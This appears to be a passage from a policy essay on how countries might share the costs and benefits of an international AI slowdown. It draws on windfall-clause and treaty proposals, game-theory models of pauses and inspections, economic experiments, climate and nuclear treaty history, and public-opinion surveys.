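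The windfall clause, also proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies may agree to this more easily while such profits are only a possibility. But if the clause applied only to profits above 1% of world output, which is now $1.2 trillion a year, no company would owe anything yet. A slowdown would also delay those profits, so the money would arrive later, although countries would need it during the slowdown. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap in 2025.

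The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund in 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres has since asked for $3 billion in voluntary contributions. That is less than the roughly $5 billion low-income countries might lose in a strict one-year slowdown. Dennis and colleagues describe a fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people around the world. Because its income would depend on those companies' profits, the fund would help people who lost work to AI if the companies grew rich, but it would be poor insurance against a slowdown that reduced profits.

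Detailed plans for a halt, such as the 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, rely more on inspection than on payment. Under that treaty, however, existing AI could stay in use, which for many adopters is worth more than a small grant. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, describes some proposals that would allow the most advanced training only in a joint international laboratory. Members would then have a stake in future models.

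In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. In Gan's summary, both countries declare their compute, let inspectors audit their data centres and make their research transparent. Each country mainly gets assurance from the other. That may be enough for two powers that both fear losing control of AI, but it offers nothing to a country that mostly fears missing out on it. Gan's main estimate is that the agreement would end more than three years before a five-year pause was over, unless inspections became much cheaper or safety research made cooperation more valuable.

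### Sharing benefits without spreading danger

The same model can help a clinic diagnose an illness and help someone design a pathogen. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing models could give dangerous capabilities to more people. It could also bring new competitors into the race, and they might skip safety tests to catch up. Giving money instead avoids most of these problems, but rich countries have a poor record of doing so. Only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

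Atoms for Peace shows how the bargain can go wrong. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s on the understanding that India would use it peacefully, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. Nuclear exporters tightened their rules in response, but the programme also helped establish the international inspections that still exist.

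The forms of sharing differ in how much danger they add and whether the provider can stop them.

| What a country receives | Main danger | Can the provider stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Low, unless it buys frontier chips | Future payments only |
| Use of a model on the provider's computers | Misuse, which the provider can watch for | Yes, at once |
| Chips delivered to the country | They could train a frontier model | Hardly, unless the chips have built-in controls |
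| A model's weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards | No |
| Safety research | Some of it also makes models more capable | No |

Remote access looks safest for the provider, which can cut off a user who breaks the rules. The provider's ability to do this is also the main drawback for a country that depends on the service, as the June suspension of Anthropic's models showed. Dennis and colleagues mention that powerful countries could use such dependence to pressure weaker ones. A treaty could reduce the risk by guaranteeing service for several years and allowing a cut-off only after an independent panel finds a serious breach.

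Sharing with a rival is more difficult. China's most obvious request in return for joining a slowdown would be more American chips, but those chips would make the slowdown harder to maintain. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At his main estimate of inspection costs, no pause between the two could hold. If inspections cost half as much, a pause could at least begin.

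Sharing what makes AI models more capable is also risky. In his model, a follower that learns from the leader 10% more slowly takes about 0.6 months longer to catch up, so a similar increase in its learning rate would shorten that time by roughly as much.

Safety research is better to give. If both countries do equally good safety research during the pause, it can last 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Sharing results helps even without an agreement. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader slows down, the follower doesn't, and both eventually finish the dangerous stage. The risk of catastrophe is 90% if the follower relies on its own weaker safety research, and 35% if it also adopts half of what the leader learns.

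*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, but admits that the line is fuzzy. Medicines, tariff cuts and money for hospitals are fairly clearly benefits. China could accept them without getting closer to a frontier model, and the United States could withhold them if China cheated. Only negotiations could reveal whether Beijing would value them as much as the chance of catching up.

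## Does perceived unfairness break agreements?

People often say that a treaty won't last if its members think it unfair. They could be making any of three separate claims: that unfair terms stop states from joining, make members leave or cheat, or reduce governments' support at home. India says the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is discriminatory and has never signed it. Mexico makes much the same complaint but has been a member from the start.

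All three claims are hard to test, because the terms a country calls unfair are usually also expensive for it. If it refuses to sign, the reason may be that the deal would leave it worse off than staying out. A party turning down terms it stood to gain from would be stronger evidence that fairness matters.

### In the laboratory

People often give up money to reject an unfair split in the ultimatum game, which economists have run since 1982. One player proposes how to split $10 with a stranger, who can accept the split or leave both of them with nothing. A stranger who cared only about money would accept $1, but roughly half of people reject offers below a fifth of the total. When economists in north-east India had players split most of a year's wages, though, almost nobody rejected even a low offer. That suggests governments with a lot to gain would accept unfair terms, although a politician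 who rejects an insulting treaty may win votes while the rest of the country bears the loss.

Countries trying to slow AI would be working together to avert a loss, which is closer to a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six players get €40 each and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches €120, the players keep the money they have left. Otherwise, they risk losing it.

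With a 90% risk of disaster, only half of the groups reached the target, even though paying €20 each would have left every player with €20, while gambling on escaping the disaster was worth about €4 on average. With a 50% risk, one group in ten succeeded, and with a 10% risk none did. All the players started with the same amount, so groups can fail to prevent a disaster even when everyone is given the same deal.

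In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added inequality to the game. They put 240 students in Magdeburg into groups of six and set the risk at 50%. A computer chose the contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it contributed €2 a round for each player. In unequal groups, it contributed €4 a round for three players and nothing for the others, so the "poor" players had €28 left when they began making their own choices and the "rich" ones had €40. In half of the groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they planned to give.

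| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made success less likely. But with so few groups, a gap as large as the one between five successes and two would arise by chance about one time in six even if inequality had no effect. The evidence that talking helped is a little stronger, and the benefit was largest in the unequal groups.

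In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich gave more until each player had paid a total of about €20. In those that failed, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17, including the rounds in which the computer chose for them. Rich players also gave more in their first free choice in successful groups (€3.17) than in failed ones (€2.06). Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor won't make up for the inaction of the rich.

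The poor players also had a selfish reason to hold back. If everyone paid €2 in each remaining round, a poor player would finish with €14. If she paid nothing and gambled, she would have an even chance of keeping €28, worth €14 on average. A rich player would finish with €26, compared with an average of €20 from gambling. Equal payments were unfair to the poor and also gained them nothing on average, so the experiment can't show whether unfairness or self-interest put them off.

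In a more recent experiment, the poorer players did pay more than their share. For *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues recruited 240 people online and put them in groups of four, two with £20 and two with £10. Each group had to raise £30 or face a 50% risk of losing the money its members had left. Before playing, participants thought on average that a fair contribution was £7.50 from a richer player and £4.04 from a poorer one. A group that followed those views would have raised about £23, which is £7 short of the target.

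Yet at least 75% of groups reached the target in every version of the game, mainly because the poorer players gave more than people had thought fair. They gave 62% of their money, while the richer players gave 48%. It made no clear difference whether players had earned their starting money or won it in a lottery.

Paying more than a fair share can be sensible late in the game. Suppose the group needs another £1.50 in the last round and a poorer player has £4 left. If she pays the £1.50, she keeps £2.50. If nobody pays, she has a 50% chance of keeping her £4, worth £2 on average. Richer players can exploit this by waiting for her to pay. Weak countries might also accept an unfair share of the cost of averting a disaster, but unlike strangers in an online game, they will deal with the same partners again and may be less helpful next time.

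Uncertainty may be a bigger obstacle than unfairness. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran another game of this kind. Players almost always did enough to avoid disaster when they knew exactly how much was needed, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Nobody knows which AI model would be the first dangerous one, so governments could fail to agree on a slowdown even if they all thought the terms were fair.

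### Do unfair terms keep states out?

The most cited example is the US Senate's vote of July 25, 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol. Senators voted 95 to 0, with five not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). Under their resolution, summarised in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, the US should not sign a climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions over the same period, or one that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not binding, but President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify Kyoto.

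In its resolution, the U.S. Senate linked fairness to cost, warning that the "disparity of treatment", together with the size of the cuts, could seriously harm the economy. If American factories had to pay for their emissions and Chinese ones didn't, jobs might move to China. Robert Byrd, who wrote the resolution with Chuck Hagel, also feared that the treaty would hurt American industry without dealing with the threat to the climate, according to the Congressional Record.

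An earlier vote suggests that cost mattered more than unequal treatment. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on ozone by 83 to 0, although it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The chemicals it covered were a small part of the economy, and American companies expected to sell the substitutes. Kyoto's exemption, unlike Montreal's, had no end date, but senators who rejected all unequal treatment would have objected to both.

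Climate talks in Copenhagen in December 2009 were supposed to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. On the second day, a newspaper published a leaked Danish draft. Developing countries calculated that it would let each person in rich countries emit nearly twice as much in 2050 as each person in poor ones. African delegates later walked out for several hours because they feared that rich countries meant to abandon the protocol.

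On the last night, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short accord among themselves. A few governments, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, refused to accept it, some because of its content and others because of how it was drafted. The conference needed consensus to adopt the accord, so it could only "take note" of it.

Complaints of unfairness therefore blocked the formal decision but didn't stop the deal. More than 100 countries associated themselves with the accord within months, and in 2010 governments adopted most of its contents in Cancún over Bolivia's objection. The lack of binding targets had more to do with the largest emitters, since China and India didn't want such targets and the US Senate probably wouldn't have ratified them.

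The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that unequal terms don't always keep states out of an agreement. It allows nuclear weapons only to the five countries that had tested one before 1967. It has about 190 members, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

Most states had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little. In return they got some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build one either, a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Many also had an American or Soviet ally pressing them to sign.

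Countries' security interests explain who joined the treaty much better than its fairness does. Indian officials have called this system "nuclear apartheid", but India also had a strong security reason to stay out. China had defeated it in a war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and the treaty would have left India without nuclear weapons. Pakistan stayed out because India did. France and China refused to join until 1992 even though the treaty put them in the privileged group.

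For AI, most countries resemble the treaty's ordinary members because they have no frontier work to give up. The few that could build frontier models but haven't yet are closer to India in 1968. They would lose the most from a freeze that locked in the leaders' advantage, so they are the most likely to stay out, and they would probably cite unfairness.

### Do they make members leave or cheat?

North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It did so in 2003 and blamed American threats. Iraq and Libya cheated, mainly out of ambition and concern for their security. Other members showed their resentment in 2017, when 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether. No nuclear power has joined the new treaty, and none of the 122 has left the old one in protest.

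A naval treaty of 1922 offers stronger support for the claim that unfairness drives members away. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō accepted the ratio for Japan because he thought his country couldn't win an arms race against American industry, but many Japanese officers saw it as an insult. After Prime Minister Hamaguchi's government signed another naval treaty with unequal limits in 1930, an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the next year. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 and was free of the limits by the end of 1936.

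Japan had also invaded Manchuria by then and wanted a navy that could keep the Americans away, so its interests had changed too. But resentment of the ratio had built up for years before that and weakened the politicians who defended the treaties. A compute cap that fixed China's share below America's would invite a similar campaign, even if Chinese leaders had privately concluded they would lose an open race.

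Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011. Its environment minister said the protocol couldn't work because it didn't cover the United States and China. Canada's emissions were also far over its target, and he put the cost of meeting it at about C$14 billion. Canada faced no penalty for leaving, so it's hard to know whether it would have stayed in a treaty that bound everyone.

President Trump called the Paris Agreement "very unfair, at the highest level, to the United States" when he announced in 2017 that he would leave it. Each member of that agreement writes its own pledge, so he could have changed the American one. If a government can call even those terms unfair, negotiators can't expect to write an AI agreement that nobody will complain about, but they can try to make leaving less attractive. Nearly every other country stayed in the Paris Agreement after the United States left.

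### Do they lose voters?

Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, asked 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary climate treaties. They randomly varied the cost, the rule for sharing it, the number of member countries, the monitoring and the penalties to measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

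- **Cost** mattered most. A treaty costing 1% of national output, or $107 a month for an average American household, was 10 percentage points less likely to be chosen than one costing half as much.
- **Membership** came next. A treaty with 160 members was 15 points more popular than one with 20.
- **The sharing rule** was worth 5 to 7 points. The least popular rule was that only rich countries should pay. People preferred sharing by present emissions, by past emissions, or with rich countries paying more than poor ones.
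- **Penalties** for missing a target helped slightly if they were low and hurt if they were high.

In the United States, each extra $10 a month in cost lowered support for a treaty by about 1.7 points. A fairer rule therefore raised support about as much as cutting the cost by $35 a month. That could matter in a close vote, but it wouldn't save an expensive treaty. All four countries are rich, so their citizens also had a selfish reason to dislike a rule that charged only rich countries.

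A slowdown might provoke less opposition than these results imply. Bechtel and Scheve told people what they would pay each month, but nobody would be given a figure for what they lost when a pay rise or a medicine arrived a year late. Shareholders would notice their losses at once and would probably be the loudest opponents.

Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Climate Change*, asked about fairness more directly in a larger survey of about 40,000 people in 20 countries. The strongest predictors of support for a climate policy were the beliefs that it would cut emissions, that it wouldn't hurt poorer households, and that it wouldn't hurt the respondent's own household. Concern about climate change predicted little, because most people were already worried. A video about the damage from climate change barely changed people's views on policy, but one explaining how the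 policies worked and whom they would affect increased support. If AI is similar, explaining what a slowdown would achieve and who would pay for it may win more support than warning people about the danger.

That finding was about fairness to poor people at home. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, used the same survey to study fairness between countries, asking how the world should divide a limited carbon budget. Equal shares per person won majority support in every country, and at least 84% of those who weren't indifferent favoured them. Grandfathering was the least popular rule everywhere.

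People often stop supporting a principle when they learn what it would cost them, so Fabre and colleagues surveyed another 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries. This time they told people that a plan to cap emissions and pay every adult an equal share of the proceeds would cost the typical person in those countries money. Three quarters of the Europeans and 54% of the Americans still supported it. When some Europeans could sign a petition whose results would go to their head of government or state, support was 7 points lower, but a large majority were still in favor.

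No government has adopted such a plan, and it rarely comes up in public debate. That a fair division can be popular without being adopted suggests that voters' sense of fairness doesn't decide what governments sign. Voters may not care enough about the issue to reward a politician for it. They also disagree about whom they have obligations to. In an American survey, Stötzer and Zimmermann (2026), in *Morality and Climate Policy Attitudes*, found more support for international burden-sharing among people with universalist morals, who give strangers nearly as much weight as people close to them.

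Voters seem to care whether other countries take part. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* also found that joint action by many countries was an important source of support, though Fabre and colleagues cite earlier studies in which action abroad made no difference.

### Is fairness only an excuse?

Sceptics think governments decide what they want and then look for a principle that supports it. In *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues asked people around the world who were involved in climate policy which fairness rules each group of countries supported. They found that the costs of the rules to those countries could explain the answers. Respondents also tended to give kinder explanations for their own side's choices.

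Ordinary people can be just as partial. In one experiment, Americans and Chinese people were offered four rules for sharing the cost of cutting emissions. Americans preferred the rule based on current emissions, and Chinese people preferred the one based on past emissions. Each group's choice was the cheapest of the four for its own country. This is hard to reconcile with the support for equal shares that Fabre and colleagues found in every country, perhaps because people think differently when they must choose between rules that are all presented as fair.

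The sceptics' theory predicts that American negotiators will favour charging by ability to pay, and Europeans will favour making the polluter pay. In the earlier division of a $100 billion bill, the United States paid far less when costs were divided by income than when they were divided by compute, and the reverse was true for the European Union.

But an argument from fairness is useful in a negotiation only if it affects the people who hear it. *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, an earlier paper by Lange, Löschel and colleagues, uses this point to predict that negotiators will push the principles that favour them, above all those that work against the most powerful parties. A weak country that can't threaten a strong one can still embarrass it, so fairness is a source of bargaining power even for a country that uses it cynically.

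Self-serving views of fairness can also be sincere, and then they can prevent a deal. In 1995 the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the file from a real lawsuit over a road accident and paid them according to the settlement they reached. When the players knew which side they would represent before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. The facts and the financial incentives were the same, so the difference came from each side convincing itself that its own case was fair. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to showing that perceived unfairness can break a deal that would have helped both sides.

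It also suggests that governments might find it easier to agree on rules for whoever leads in AI in 2035 than on rules for the United States and China today. But both governments already have a fair idea of who will lead then, so they are in much the same position as the players who knew their side before reading the file.

The sceptics are mostly right that states sign treaties out of self-interest. Interests explain most of who joined the nuclear and ozone treaties, and much of the fight over Kyoto. Fairness seems to matter more when the terms leave a country nearly indifferent about signing, and it can affect how politicians defend a deal once they have signed it.

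### What this means for AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 about what they want from AI rules. Each respondent compared nine pairs of hypothetical rules for AI at work, in policing and in war. The rules differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote them, and whether they were national or international.

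People chose rules aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than rules aimed at innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two choices. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People in most countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were China and the United States, whose agreement a slowdown would need. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

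Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules matching public preferences are more likely to last, but they measured only the preferences. They also didn't mention a price to respondents. Someone who prefers safety to innovation in general may change her mind when she hears what a slowdown would cost her, as many respondents did in Bechtel and Scheve's climate study. There appears to be no published survey or experiment on how people think countries should share the costs of slowing AI. Researchers could quite easily adapt the climate studies by replacing emissions cuts with an AI slowdown.

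For now, the available evidence comes from climate and nuclear agreements, and how well it applies to AI depends on how many countries a slowdown needs. If only the United States and China must agree, fairness probably matters less, because two governments can adjust the terms until both gain, without finding a general principle that 190 others would accept. But either government can block or end the deal, and two rivals watch each other's share closely, as Congress did after SALT I.

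The more countries an agreement needs, the more likely it is to fail because one of them finds it unfair. Suppose each country whose signature is essential has an independent 10% chance of refusing because it finds the terms insulting. Two countries would both sign 81% of the time, ten would all sign 35% of the time, and twenty only 12%. In the laboratory games, a generous player can make up for a mean one, but one country's restraint can't make up for another country building a dangerous model.

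Even a deal between two powers would need others to help enforce it. Customs officers would have to find smuggled chips, data-centre hosts would have to report unusual work, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to say what they had sold and to whom. In Gan's main example, cheating stops being worthwhile once a secret programme has a 32% chance of being found in time. If the two powers' own intelligence agencies would find only 20% of such programmes, cheating would still be worthwhile. If reports from other countries would independently expose 20%, the combined detection rate would be 36%, which is enough to deter it.

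A government that resents a treaty can withhold this kind of help without leaving the treaty or breaking any rule. Its customs office can be slow, or inspect the wrong containers. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked countries to accept stricter checks, and well over 100 have done so. Brazil has refused, so inspectors have less access there. It argues that countries without nuclear weapons shouldn't take on more duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. It also wants to protect its own enrichment technology, so this argument may be partly an excuse.

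Resentment over AI is already visible. James Görgen, who advises Brazil's industry ministry, complains in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) that poorer countries may take part in AI "on the cost side alone", supplying data, energy and minerals while the gains go to companies in two countries. He also objects that the heads of American AI companies are designing the institutions that would regulate them. Countries that feel this way could turn to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other countries founded in July. The organization could split the group of countries that would have to share information about chips and data centres.

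Treating these countries well from the start would cost less than paying for their help one at a time. The 190 or so members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted an unequal deal partly because it gave them something they could use. A slowdown agreement could offer countries access to existing models and a say in how inspections work, neither of which would weaken the limits on frontier training. The main powers have less reason to offer this if they can do most of the enforcement with satellites, chip tracking and their own spies.
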